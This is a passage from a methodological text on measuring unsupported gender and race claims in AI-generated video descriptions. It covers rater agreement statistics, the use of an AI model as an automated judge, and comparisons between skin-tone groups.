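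The rewritten narration, which begins "A cook with cropped grey hair and brown skin", contains only one identity claim, the "her" at second 38. The colleague's remark supports that claim, so the narration scores zero for unsupported claims. A word-overlap score would still rank its opening line below the original draft if the reference were "A man chops chillies".

### When raters disagree

Raters can disagree with their own earlier judgments. Rios and colleagues had two professional describers each judge 90 descriptions twice. Their overall star ratings were fairly stable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for the Italian describer and 0.80 for the German one. But the Italian describer's kappa was only 0.29 for the tag "bad character description" and 0.19 for "missing name". The "missing name" tag depends on whether a listener would already know who is meant, which is hard to judge from a short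 excerpt.

Requiring a source and a time should make judgements more consistent, because a second rater can check them. It also shows why raters disagree. If one rater missed the colleague saying "she", adding it to the list resolves the disagreement. If they disagree about whether a surname establishes ethnicity, the instructions should settle the question for everyone. Under the definitions used here, a surname does not establish ethnicity.

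Two careful people can disagree about whether a fact matters to the video because they want different things from a description. When they do, it is better to report the omission rate under both a strict and a generous list of relevant facts than to force a single answer.

Suppose two raters judge 60 claims that System A made about identity in videos showing 100 people. They agree that 42 claims are unsupported and 12 are supported, and they split on the other six, with each rater calling three of them unsupported. Their agreement is 90%, and kappa is 0.73. System A makes 0.42 unsupported claims per person if both raters must call a claim unsupported, and 0.48 if only one must. A difference between two systems smaller than this 0.06 gap may come from the raters rather than the systems.

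A majority vote among raters can settle what the clip contains, but not a person's race, ethnicity or gender. If three raters all think the cook looks Hispanic, the claim that the cook is Hispanic is still unsupported.

### Using an AI model as a judge

Human raters are slow, and a developer may want to test a system after every change. An AI model can probably do the third step well, because finding words such as "man", "she" and "waitress" in a text is simple. Judging whether the video supports them is harder, because the model has to connect the colleague's "she" with the cook and may treat short hair as enough evidence for "man".

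One precaution is to give the judge the description, the transcript, the on-screen text and the human list of evidence, but no pictures, so that it can't infer the cook's gender from her haircut. The judge needs the human list because a transcript alone doesn't show whom "she" refers to. It should also name a source for every claim it accepts, as human raters do. The judge should come from a different developer than the system under test, since related models may make the same mistakes.

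Before relying on an AI judge, a developer should compare it with human raters on a few hundred claims and report its accuracy for gender and race separately. Suppose System A makes 45 unsupported claims, 35 about gender and 10 about race. A judge that catches all 10 racial claims but misses 20 of the gender claims would produce a rate of 0.25 unsupported claims per person instead of 0.45, and would greatly understate how often the system makes unsupported claims about gender. Such a judge might still rank two versions of a system correctly, but not if they differ mainly in their use of gendered words.

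### Comparing groups without guessing again

The protocol's last measure is whether descriptions include identity claims more often for some people than for others. To check this, a tester has to sort people into groups, and could easily end up making the same kind of guesses that the protocol is supposed to measure.

Testers can use people's own statements of their identity, which some picture and video datasets record and some clips contain. The people who make these statements may not be typical, though. For example, a documentary in which everyone talks about their background gives a describer more evidence than a street scene does.

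When the people in a video are strangers, it is better to group them by skin tone than by race. Several raters can rate each person's skin tone on a fixed scale after looking at more than one shot. Suppose System A describes 50 people with lighter skin and 50 with darker skin, and mentions race for 2 of the lighter-skinned people (4%) and 12 of the darker-skinned people (24%). The gap is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 points, but a gap of zero is unlikely.

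This comparison should include supported claims as well as unsupported ones, because a system that labels only people who aren't white makes white the default, even if the labels are correct.

Testers can also group people by perceived race if the question is how a system treats people who look a certain way, as it was in the LAION-400M audit. The raters who assign those labels should not also judge whether claims are supported, and the labels should appear only in group totals. The edited photographs that Chen and colleagues made don't require anyone to be classified, because the tester already knows which version is which.

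Equal treatment isn't enough. In one video task in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, models had to recognise what people were doing, and accuracy varied little between groups. But the models answered "standing" for 66% to 88% of the clips, whoever was in them. System B would also show no gap between groups, because it doesn't describe anyone's identity.
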